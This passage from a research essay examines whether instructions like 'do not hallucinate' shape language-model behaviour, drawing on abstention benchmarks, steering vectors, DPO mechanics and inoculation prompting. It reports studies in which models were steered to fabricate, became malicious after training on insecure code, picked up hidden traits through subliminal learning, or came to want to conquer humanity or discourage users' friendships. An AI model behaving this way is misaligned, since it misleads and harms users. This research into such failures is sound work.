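These results partly answer Goldberg's closing question about the side effects of always avoiding hallucination. A model that takes "evidence" to mean the text in its prompt stops answering from memory, which is much of what people use chatbots for. An instruction that also accepts the model's own knowledge as evidence should have milder side effects, but then the model has to estimate whether its answers are correct, and it will withhold some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

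Conversation could become slower too. The AbstentionBench prompt tells the model not to assume what the user means. If someone asks when "we" last missed the NCAA basketball tournament, it is sensible to ask which team they support, but a model that asked for clarification whenever a request was slightly vague would be tiresome.

Telling a model not to fabricate could make its longer answers less detailed, but the evidence for this comes from training rather than instructions. Tian and colleagues' model wrote biographies with fewer correct claims after training on labels based on its own consistency. The effect on fiction is harder to assess because both studies of abstention concentrate on factual questions. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately left out a set of counterfactual questions because speculation or creativity might be the better response. An overcautious model would do the most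 harm on those questions, so the small downside they report does not cover a case like Apple's bakery game.

Training a model to be more accurate may also make it abstain less often. AbstentionBench compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, both without the special system prompt.

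| Model | Correct answers | Appropriate abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points and lowered abstention by 20 and 28 points. One question asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall but left out the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted the omission several times and tried various lengths, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In these cases, the models seem to have the ability that Goldberg requires but don't use it by default.

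The trade-off is probably avoidable. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it comes from rewarding clear-cut correct answers in training, and recommend adding uncertain cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, abstained on 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69 percent, and was more accurate than GPT-4o.

### Did preference pairs cause the effect?

Even if GPT-4o's drop from 30 percent to zero held up in a larger test, it would not show that preference pairs had taught the model what the instruction means. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. The model might have learned from supervised examples of abstention, or from reinforcement learning with some other reward. Or it might have had no special training for this case. "Abstain if the evidence is insufficient" is an ordinary conditional command, and a model that is good at following commands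 in general may follow it too.

The Flan-T5-xxl result described earlier shows that this kind of effect doesn't require preference pairs, since that model had instruction tuning but no preference fine-tuning. Comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o doesn't help identify the cause, because the two models differ in much more than their preference data.

Open models offer a better test when their developers release a copy from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Tülu 3, which it built from Meta's Llama 3.1 through supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copy from each stage without the abstention prompt.

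| Stage | Correct answers, 8B | Appropriate abstention, 8B | Correct answers, 70B | Appropriate abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before these stages | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised training | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both sizes and accuracy by 9, so preference training can improve the two together. But the prompts contained no instruction to abstain, so the models abstained more without being told to. The gain in abstention may also overstate what the models learned about uncertainty in general, because Tülu's training data overlaps with the benchmark's sources. The training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and seven of AbstentionBench's question sets come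 from the same collection.

Researchers could test Goldberg's claim by repeating this comparison with and without "do not hallucinate", using "Do not rhyme" as a control. If the instruction lowered fabrication by 5 points after supervised training and by 20 points after DPO, then DPO would have strengthened the model's response to the phrase. If it lowered fabrication by 20 points at both stages, DPO would not have strengthened that response.

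Studies would need to report the fabrication rates with and without the instruction, not just the difference between them. If DPO reduced the rate without the instruction from 40 to 20 percent, and the instruction halved the rate both before and after DPO, the instruction's effect would shrink from 20 to 10 percentage points even though its relative effect stayed the same.

Even if the effect were larger after DPO, researchers would not know which pairs produced it. Tülu's training data is public, so they could search it for instructions about guessing or hallucination, delete those instructions, and repeat the DPO stage with the same responses. If the effect disappeared, that would suggest it depended on pairing those instructions with the responses, as Goldberg proposes. If it remained, the model would have learned to obey the phrase from its other training, perhaps from practice with unrelated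 instructions.

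## What changes inside a model when a phrase comes to control a behaviour?

If deleting the training instructions about guessing made the effect disappear, that would show that training had connected the words to the behaviour, but not how. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find that out. If "do not hallucinate" works as Goldberg supposes, something in the activations should control fabrication, and the phrase should change it.

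### A direction computed from pairs

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The simplest way to compute one is to average differences over contrastive pairs:

v = (1/n) · Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and h(x, y) is the vector of activations at a chosen layer when the model reads question x followed by answer y. The answer yᵢ⁺ shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ shows its opposite. Averaging cancels most of what differs from pair to pair and keeps what the pairs have in common. While the model writes, researchers add α · v at that layer. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Unlike a probe, this intervention tests whether the activations affect the output.

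Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed such a vector for hallucination from 1,000 two-option questions written by GPT-4. One question is whether the Marauder's Map, a magical map from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering the First World War. Each question appears in a pair of prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end.

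They then gave Llama 2 13B Chat 50 new questions, with and without the vector. They also tried two system prompts, "You hallucinate a lot" and "You are very accurate", which *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* later used for training. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the hallucinated option.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
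| None | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| "You hallucinate a lot..." | 47% | 52% | 87% |
| "You are very accurate..." | 42% | 47% | 68% |

Without the vector, asking for accuracy lowered the probability by 7 points, and asking for hallucination had no effect. Subtracting the vector lowered it by 12 points, and adding it raised it by 24. So this model had a direction that controlled its choices, but the instructions activated it only weakly. Llama 2 is long obsolete, and newer models respond much more strongly to such descriptions, but the gap illustrates how a model can have the ability to control a behaviour when the words for it are only weakly linked to that ability.

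The vector also worked when the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat generated its own answers. One question about the traditional filling of Mexican tacos included the premise that they are often made with pages from old books. The model described shredded meat with spices when the vector was added, and rejected the premise when it was subtracted.

Ordinary supervised training did worse than subtracting the vector when the model wrote freely. Panickssery and colleagues trained the 7B model to pick the accurate option, and the average probability of the hallucinated one fell from 81 to 32 percent. But GPT-4's rating of hallucination in the model's free writing rose from 3.28 to 3.96 out of 10. Subtracting the vector from the untrained model lowered the rating to 2.60. The researchers didn't tune the training settings, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it is further evidence that training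 a model to choose the right option may not make its writing more truthful.

Subtracting the vector lowered the 13B model's average probability for the correct answer on a two-option version of MMLU from 63 to 57 percent. Subtracting most of the other behaviour vectors also lowered it, by 2 to 5 points, so much of the drop may come from disturbing the activations in any way.

### Learning the direction from preferences

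Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, objected that the activations at an answer letter may not represent what the model would write next. In one example, they appended the option to secretly keep some buried gold and added the wealth-seeking vector, but the model went on to recommend honesty.

Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization, learns the vector with a loss like that of DPO. Let y₁ be a fabricated response and y₂ an honest one. The loss for one pair is

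−log σ(d · β · {log [π(y₁ | x, d · v) / π(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x, d · v) / π(y₂ | x)]})

where π(y | x, d · v) is the probability of a response after d · v has been added to the activations at one layer. Training picks d at random as +1 or −1. When d is +1, the loss rewards a vector that makes fabrication more likely. When d is −1, it rewards the opposite. This is the same idea as reversed pairs, with the sign of the vector in place of the instruction. The model's own parameters stay frozen, so there is no unconditional shift.

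GPT-4 rated how much Llama-2-7b-chat fabricated in its answers to held-out hallucination questions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the learned vector raised the average from 1.37 to 2.64. In one example, the model agreed that NATO was a rock band from 30 countries and praised its music. It corrected the question when the vector was subtracted instead. Cao and colleagues report that the vector also reduces hallucination and that simpler vectors barely have an effect in either direction. But the evidence is much stronger for inducing fabrication than for preventing it, because the model's starting average was already close to the minimum of 1 and had little room to improve.

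A vector learned this way may also control more than the intended behaviour, such as how long answers are or how much they hedge. *YaPO* (2026) criticizes the method for entangling features, and learns its vectors in the space of a sparse autoencoder, where each vector can use only a few features.

Ordinary DPO may work in a similar way. As in the account of likelihood displacement, training on two one-token responses can push the final activations along the difference between the tokens' vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore approximates DPO as adding one direction to the activations, h₀(x) + α · d, where h₀(x) is the activations before training and d is now the added direction.

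If α is the same for every prompt, the shift is unconditional. For "do not hallucinate" to control the behaviour, α has to be large when the phrase is in the prompt and close to zero when it isn't. A steering experiment can't show whether a model does this, because a researcher sets α by hand instead of letting the phrase change the activations.

### How a system prompt reaches the direction

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses contrasting prompts to derive a vector for each trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and builds on it. Each trait has five pairs of system prompts, and in each pair one prompt brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The model answers the same 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 responses. The persona vector is the average activation over the responses to the prompts that bring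 the trait out, minus the average over the responses to the prompts that suppress it.

One of the traits is hallucination, defined as making up facts to seem knowledgeable when the model lacks information. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of a trait is enough to extract its vector automatically. Developers can then monitor how far a model's activations lie along the vector, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait.

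Izawa and colleagues looked for where such prompts take effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser" persona. In each model, the persona direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. They scored every attention head in that layer by how much its output contributed to the direction. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six traits: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama.

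To check that the prompts act through these heads, they kept the trait-inducing system prompts and set the heads' outputs to zero. In Qwen, they removed the leading heads of layer 20, then those of layers 15 and 19. The trait scores dropped sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect, and the responses stayed coherent.

This is close to what Goldberg means by grounding, since the request has much less effect without the mechanism. But control is sometimes less concentrated. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of two larger models, gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

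### Is the model acting a part?

Since the same heads carry humour, malice and hallucination, they may implement something like "behave as the prompt describes". A model told to hallucinate may then invent things as part of a role, without changing how it usually handles questions it can't answer. The test questions in the earlier work don't test that handling either, because Llama 2 has presumably learned that the Marauder's Map is fictional and that NATO is a military alliance. A vector that makes it say otherwise controls whether it contradicts what it has learned, whereas "do not hallucinate" has to control what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

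Some of Izawa and colleagues' results suggest that hallucination is not purely a matter of style. In Qwen, steering towards it worked best at layer 19 instead of layer 20. Steering hallucination changed MMLU scores by more than 0.5 percent, which steering the other five traits did not. In Llama, steering the three heads produced less hallucination than steering all the activations just after the attention layer. The highest average trait score, out of 100, that each method reached while the text stayed coherent was 38.5 for the heads and 56.3 for all the activations. This comparison is imprecise because the judge's coherence score is also higher when the text has no hallucinations, which makes it hard for a model to score well on both.

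Asking an easy question under a prompt to hallucinate could help show whether a model is acting or has really lost restraint. Asked for the capital of France, a model that is acting might answer "Lyon", while one that has only stopped holding back its guesses would still answer "Paris" and make things up only about unfamiliar subjects like the footbridge.

Neither outcome would show that the opposite instruction works. When Izawa and colleagues subtract a persona vector to suppress a trait, the prompt has usually just induced that trait, so the model returns to something like its normal behaviour. Most users want the model to fabricate less than normal, which requires the phrase to make the answer depend on a signal that the model lacks knowledge. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a model can encode whether it knows about an entity and still prefer specific answers to safely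 general ones when it doesn't.

Researchers could test whether "do not hallucinate" acts through a model's unknown-entity feature. They could measure how much more often the model abstains on unfamiliar subjects when given the phrase, then disable the feature and measure again. If the phrase no longer had an effect, it had been acting through that feature. If it still increased abstention as much as before, and did so equally on famous subjects, it had probably made the model more cautious in general.

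### What preference training alters

None of these experiments shows how training creates a link. The most detailed work on what DPO changes inside a model concerns toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019. They looked at its MLP layers, which consist of many neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and adds

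g(k · h) · v

to the activations h, where g is a fixed function. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines which words become more likely when it is. By comparing value vectors with a probe for toxicity, the researchers found neurons that promote insults and swear words.

In one study, researchers used DPO to train a language model to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. Its toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but none of its parameters changed much, including the toxic value vectors. Many small changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state h out of the region where the toxic neurons become active. Training had bypassed these neurons without removing them, and multiplying the key vectors of just seven of them by ten raised the score back to 0.458.

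Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took each model before DPO and set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241. Changing only the 256 most toxic neurons reduced it to 0.488, about 3 percent of DPO's reduction. Across the four models, this share ranged from 2.5 to 24 percent.

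Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved the activations away from toxicity and the rest moved them towards it, so toxicity fell overall. Some of the helpful neurons push against toxic language, and training made these more active. Changing all the neurons in the four groups the later study identified brought Llama's score down to 0.278. These findings change the earlier account of which neurons matter, but the value vectors still hardly changed.

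DPO leaves the old mechanism in place, which suits Goldberg's purposes. A model that fabricates less only when told to must keep its usual way of answering all other prompts. It would need to learn an offset that appears when the phrase is present. The toxicity pairs contained no instruction, so nothing in that training favoured making the offset conditional on one.

Hallucination training is less certain to produce such a simple offset. Toxicity is visible in individual words, so a neuron that promotes insults promotes toxicity in almost any context. But a name like "Thomas Reed" can be correct in an answer about one bridge and fabricated in an answer about another, so any offset against fabrication has to depend on what the model knows about the question.

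Chat training may create some of the features such an offset would need. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one set of features. Among the features specific to the chat model, two respond when a user states something false, one when a request leaves out necessary information, and one when the model lacks access to information it needs.

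This seems to conflict with the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that features from the base model control refusal in the chat model. Both can be true if the base model recognizes familiar names and chat training adds features for situations that arise in conversation, such as a user's mistaken premise. But the feature descriptions are interpretations of the text that activates them, and chat training usually has several stages. We can't tell from the comparison whether preference pairs created these features, or whether an instruction can make the model rely on them more.

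### Naming a trait during training

The clearest evidence that naming a learned behaviour can control when it appears comes from research that aimed to suppress a behaviour rather than elicit it. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reduces this by naming the bad trait in training, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. The trained model showed no emergent misalignment when tested without a system prompt or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

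The model had still learned the behaviour. "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, so wording similar to the training prompt was enough. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree.

That last result suggests a risk in training a model on opposite instructions about hallucination. The prompt "You write secure code" triggered the bad behaviour even though it means the opposite of what the model learned to do, presumably because it mentions code. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to fabricate answers when told to "hallucinate freely", the phrase "do not hallucinate" might partly trigger fabrication too. It may be safer to use an opposite instruction that shares no words with "do not hallucinate", such as "make up whatever you like".

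The toy model with two parameters predicted that an instruction in every training prompt would produce a large unconditional shift, and inoculation seems to contradict this. The reason may be that the phrase used in inoculation already worked before training. Suppose it raises the chance of an unwanted answer from 0.50 to 0.90, so b starts at 2.2. In supervised training, the gradient on a and b is proportional to the probability the model gives the other answer, which starts at 0.10 instead of 0.50. By the time the chance with the phrase reaches 0.95, the chance without it has risen only to 0.59. If the phrase had had no effect at the start, the chance without it would have risen to 0.81.

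In the toy model, DPO offers no such protection. Its margin starts at zero even if the phrase already works, so by the time the margin reaches 2.2, the chance of the behaviour without the phrase has risen from 0.50 to 0.75. This is only an inference, but it fits Gallego's ordinary DPO runs, where the restriction spread even though the models had responded to the restrictive prompt before training. A developer who wants preference training to affect the model only when a phrase is present should therefore not assume that naming the behaviour in the phrase is enough.

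### Recovering the lesson as a prompt

Reading such pairs before training may not reveal what they will teach a model. In subliminal learning, a model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats, although the data never mentions cats. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover what such data teaches as a readable system prompt.

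Their reasoning starts from data that a model wrote under some prompt s*. If the same model tries to predict the data under another prompt s, its average loss is

L(s) = H + KL(p* ‖ pₛ)

where p* and pₛ are the model's distributions over responses under the two prompts. H is the unavoidable uncertainty of the data, which doesn't depend on s. KL measures how far pₛ is from p*, and it is zero only if the two are identical. No prompt can therefore beat the original, and under mild conditions no other prompt can equal it. Instead of training the model on the data, one can search for the prompt with the lowest loss.

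Searching over all possible texts is impractical, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first optimizes 128 vectors in place of the system prompt, as Jones and colleagues did to reduce hallucination. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. The model writes candidate prompts one sentence at a time, and the search keeps the four that best predict the data. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE 20 times on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table below includes LARGO and GBDA, two of the earlier methods they compared with SALVE.

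| System prompt | Loss on new data | Chose the animal as favourite | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 98% | |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

GBDA's prompts predicted the numbers almost as well as LARGO's but were close to gibberish, so a low loss alone doesn't guarantee a useful description.

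Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to preference data, using the DPO loss. When another method selected pairs from a real preference dataset that agreed with a chosen prompt, SALVE reliably detected that prompt. Ordinary preference data is harder because the labels may not follow any single instruction.

The search uses the model as it was before training. If it finds a readable prompt that fits the pairs well, the untrained model must already connect those words with much of what the pairs teach, so training would strengthen or redirect an existing link instead of creating one. Finding such a prompt doesn't guarantee that training on the pairs will teach the behaviour. SALVE recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the model trained on them. Changing the training helped, for instance by updating only the token embeddings.

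A developer could check whether preference pairs teach the wrong property by removing "do not hallucinate" from their prompts and searching for the replacement text that best predicts the preferences. If the search returned "answer in one sentence", the pairs would be teaching brevity, and the developer could rebuild them before training the model. Nobody appears to have tried this on pairs about hallucination.

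## How does this compare with learning to follow other instructions?

If a search over prompts finds readable words that fit the preference data, the model must already connect those words with the behaviour before fine-tuning. For ordinary requests, very little training seems to be enough to bring out that connection. "Do not hallucinate" is probably harder, and Goldberg's two conditions, ability and grounding, help show why.

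### Three kinds of instruction

The table compares three instructions: "do not hallucinate" when a model answers questions from memory, a limit that software can check, and a request about style.

| Instruction | Ability it needs | What can label a response | How failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use at most 50 words" | Keeping track of length while writing | A program that counts | A 63-word reply |
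| "Write for a ten-year-old" | Writing simply | A person or a judge model | Prose that is too hard, or too babyish |
| "Do not hallucinate" | Noticing that there is nothing to recall | A comparison with what this model has learned | A fluent sentence that reads like a true one |

Word limits are the easiest to label, because a program can label any number of new responses without error. Labeling style requires a judge, and judges disagree about borderline cases, but they can decide from the response alone. The right label for "do not hallucinate" also depends on what the model knows, and training changes that. Overdoing this instruction is also harder to spot. A two-word reply to a request for at most 50 words is obviously unhelpful, but "I don't know" looks like obedience even when the model knew the answer.

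An instruction to stay faithful to a supplied text is closer to a style instruction, because a judge can compare the response with the text. Apple's mail prompt, which supplies the email, is therefore an easier case than a question about an obscure footbridge.

Even for the easier kinds of instruction, results depend heavily on the grader. *VerIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), with rewards from both code and a judge model. The trained model followed 84.5 percent of IFEval's prompts. This fell to 76.2 percent without the code checks and 74.7 percent without the judge. On another benchmark, CFBench, dropping the code made little difference, but dropping the judge lowered the score from 72 to 59 percent. Replacing the judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a non-reasoning model more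 than twice its size lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. The choice of judge should matter even more for "do not hallucinate", because some of the evidence needed to grade it is inside the model, whereas these constraints can be graded from the text alone.

### Is contrast needed at all?

Goldberg expects contrastive examples to teach a model to connect the words of an instruction to the behaviour. But a model can learn to follow everyday requests without such examples, and even without seeing any instructions in training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a dataset of 1,030 instructions with good responses, deleted the instructions, and used the responses alone to train two base models, which had previously had only their initial training on text. The models might see a recipe for tiramisu, for example, without the request for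 it.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single narrow task, and they wrote rules by hand that adjust a base model's output without training it. They compared both approaches with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better of two answers to a general request. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

| Adaptation | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
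|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not tested |

A model trained only on poems would still write a recipe when asked for one. The chess-trained models were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Regardless of what the user asks for, the three rules gradually raise the chance of ending the response, penalize repeated words, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

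Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that base models already match responses to instructions. They checked whether a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4 percent of the time before any tuning and 77.4 percent after instruction tuning. The base model failed to answer requests because it gave other text an even higher probability. For example, a base model might follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with a request for a cake recipe.

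A little algebra shows why training on responses alone can be enough. Suppose it multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor g(y) that is the same for every instruction s:

p′(y | s) = p(y | s) · g(y) / Z(s)

Here p is the base model, p′ is the tuned one, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio p′(y₁ | s) / p′(y₂ | s) is the base model's ratio times g(y₁)/g(y₂). Changing the instruction therefore changes the odds between two responses by the same factor as before training.

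Suppose that after a request for a recipe, the base model has a 0.9 percent chance of writing a recipe, a 0.1 percent chance of writing a poem, and a 99 percent chance of writing another request. After a request for a poem, the recipe and poem figures swap. Training then makes recipes and poems a thousand times more likely relative to everything else. The chance of a recipe is now 82 percent after the recipe request and 9 percent after the poem request. Training has widened the gap between these two chances from 0.8 to 73 percentage points, although the training data contained no requests.

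The same could happen with "do not hallucinate". Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of saying "I don't know", and adding the phrase triples the odds, raising the chance to 2.9 percent. Training with no instruction in any prompt then multiplies the odds of abstaining by 50, with or without the phrase. The chance becomes 34 percent without the phrase and 60 percent with it, so the instruction effect grows from about 2 percentage points to 27. A larger instruction effect after DPO would therefore not prove that the pairs had taught the model anything about the phrase. Researchers would also need to compare the odds. If the phrase still triples them, training has made an existing link more visible.

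### What pretraining may not supply

Hewitt and colleagues make a strong case that tuning brings out links more than it creates them. One weakness is that the base models' pretraining may have included instruction data. Nobody can rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and its results were similar. Kung and Peng's *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) also questioned instruction tuning. According to Hewitt and colleagues, removing either the task description or the worked example from the training prompts reduced performance less than one would expect.

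But their evidence is about requests that name what to produce. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a model can rank the recipe above a poem by topic alone. "Do not hallucinate" leaves the topic unchanged and restricts how the model may answer. AlpacaEval doesn't test such restrictions separately, so a model could win many comparisons without following them.

The Pink Elephant study gives a reason to doubt that learning to follow other instructions is enough. The OpenHermes models had already learned to follow instructions, but telling them to avoid a topic had no useful effect until they were trained with DPO. By contrast, Flan-T5-xxl responded to a sentence about unanswerable questions without preference fine-tuning, perhaps because that sentence specified what to write.

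Questions about a model's own knowledge pose a deeper problem, because when people write "I don't know" in a forum or an interview, the words reflect what the writer knew. A model that learns to predict such text learns which questions people tend to be unable to answer, and those aren't always the ones it can't answer itself. For example, it may know a date that almost nobody would remember. Ferrando and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma already had features for unfamiliar names, so pretraining can supply both the words and a signal of unfamiliarity. But pretraining is least likely to supply the connection between them.

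Some of the changes that make a base model helpful could work against that connection. One of the hand-written rules sharply lowers the probability of words such as "I" and "We", because the base model used them to refuse requests it should have answered. This rule would presumably also make "I don't know" less likely as an answer to any question.

Before building any preference pairs, a developer could measure how much "do not hallucinate" already affects the base model by comparing its odds of abstaining rather than fabricating with and without the phrase. If the phrase raises those odds for unfamiliar names but not for famous ones, examples of good abstention might be enough. If the phrase makes no difference, training that scales the odds equally on every prompt cannot create one, and the developer needs data in which the preferred response depends on the phrase.

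In the single-task experiments, the model trained on maths wrote in the style of its training solutions only when a request resembled those problems, but it still ended most answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions had. A developer who teaches "do not hallucinate" on trivia questions therefore can't assume that the model will show the same restraint with biographies or mail, though a habit of wording, such as opening with an apology, might carry over to everything.

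### Will it obey a paraphrase?

A user who doesn't know the term "hallucination" may write "stick to what you know" instead. Research on checkable constraints suggests that models often learn little beyond the instructions they practised. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the IFBench benchmark, concludes that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have difficulty with new ones. The benchmark was challenging even for models trained specifically to follow precise instructions. Li and colleagues' model likewise improved far more on familiar types of constraint than on IFBench.

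*VerIF* reports more encouraging results. Its model improved on most of the constraint types in IFEval, including some outside the five it was trained on, though the gains were larger on the types it was trained on. The two findings are compatible if the starting model had seen IFEval's constraints in earlier training, because tuning could then bring back a skill it had already learned. IFBench uses constraints that models are less likely to have seen, so it is the better guide to how they handle new instructions.

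This is less clear evidence about how a model handles new wording for an old instruction. An unfamiliar constraint may require an ability the model never practised, such as placing a keyword in a particular sentence. "Stick to what you know" requires the same ability as "do not hallucinate", so only the grounding has to transfer to the new wording. That should be easier, but it depends on how similarly the model represents the two phrases.

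The toy model can show this if each instruction s is represented by a list of numbers φ(s) and the chance of an honest answer is σ(w · φ(s)). Training on one phrase moves w in the direction of φ(s). If it raises the log-odds to 2.2 for that phrase, the log-odds for another phrase s′ become

2.2 · k, where k = [φ(s) · φ(s′)] / [φ(s) · φ(s)]

If k is 0.8, the chance of an honest answer is 0.85 with the new phrase, nearly as high as the 0.90 with the old one. If k is 0.2, the chance falls to 0.61, not far above the 0.50 for a prompt with no instruction. The formula doesn't directly account for meaning, so "Feel free to hallucinate", which shares its most distinctive word with the trained phrase, would raise the chance of an honest answer to 0.82 if its k were 0.7.

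Training on several phrasings of the instruction would push w towards what they have in common. The developer should also include sentences that mention hallucination without forbidding it, such as a request to explain the term, and train the model to keep its usual behaviour on those.

However, the phrasings don't all mean the same thing. "Use only the text below" requires faithfulness to the text, while "say only what is true" requires factuality. "Stick to what you know" comes closest to what the internal signals track, since it tells the model to leave out whatever it has not learned. It would be the wrong instruction in Apple's mail program, because it seems to let the model add facts from memory. It is also an idiom for avoiding unfamiliar subjects, so a model might change the topic. Training a model to treat all these phrases the same way would make it more consistent, but it would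 lose distinctions that users may want.

### Learning from descriptions

A model can also learn a behaviour from documents that only describe it. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant information is in the training data, not the prompt. Models trained on descriptions of fictitious characters could behave like one of them when the prompt contained a clue to its identity.

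Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied the effect of training on documents that describe two behaviours together. One of their characters, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained a model to predict the combined text. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that showed only the character's first behaviour.

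The second behaviour never appeared after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. When fine-tuning followed the documents, it appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the character and on which of two models was trained. Models whose fine-tuning taught them only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. The link was fairly specific. After the Quanquer documents, fine-tuning on an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics produced the wish to conquer humanity in only 10 percent of responses. Each figure is based on ten questions with ten sampled answers each, so the rates are rough.

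Prompts had a similar effect without the fine-tuning, which is the result closest to Goldberg's question. Hahm and colleagues used system prompts to ask the document-trained model for the first behaviour, without mentioning the second. The second appeared in 45 to 56 percent of responses, compared with none in a model that had not been trained on the documents. A phrase can therefore trigger a behaviour even if no training example showed the model responding to that phrase.

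The documents still contained some contrast, but they described it instead of demonstrating it. The instructions for writing about a third character, who loves owls and acacia trees, specify that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. At least for the owl lover and Quanquer, all the published descriptions of this kind also distinguish the character from general AI assistants. Hahm and colleagues did not test documents without these statements, so part of the specificity may come from them.

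A developer could try to teach restraint the same way, by writing documents about an assistant that admits ignorance when told "do not hallucinate" and otherwise offers its best guess. Hahm and colleagues cite a method called model spec midtraining, in which documents about the desired behaviour help later fine-tuning to generalize as intended. But restraint has to depend on the question, unlike a preference for acacia trees, which is the same in every conversation. Training on the documents might produce an assistant that answers "I don't know" to every question, even when asked for the capital of France. Hahm and colleagues did not test any instruction about a model's own knowledge.

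Existing text may also lead a model to associate the word "hallucination" with assistants that make things up, because many articles on the subject describe AI assistants inventing court cases or quotations. That would give some support to the worry, raised under Goldberg's note, that the word itself encourages fabrication. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

A model can also link two behaviours that no document describes together, if each is paired with a third. When one set of documents paired behaviours A and B and another set paired B and C, fine-tuning on A led the model to show C in 64 to 100 percent of responses. This complicates the proposed experiment of deleting instructions about guessing from Tülu's preference data. If "do not hallucinate" still had an effect after the deletion, the source could be a chain of pretraining documents, none of which mentions both the phrase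 and the behaviour.

### Can a system of symbols ground anything?

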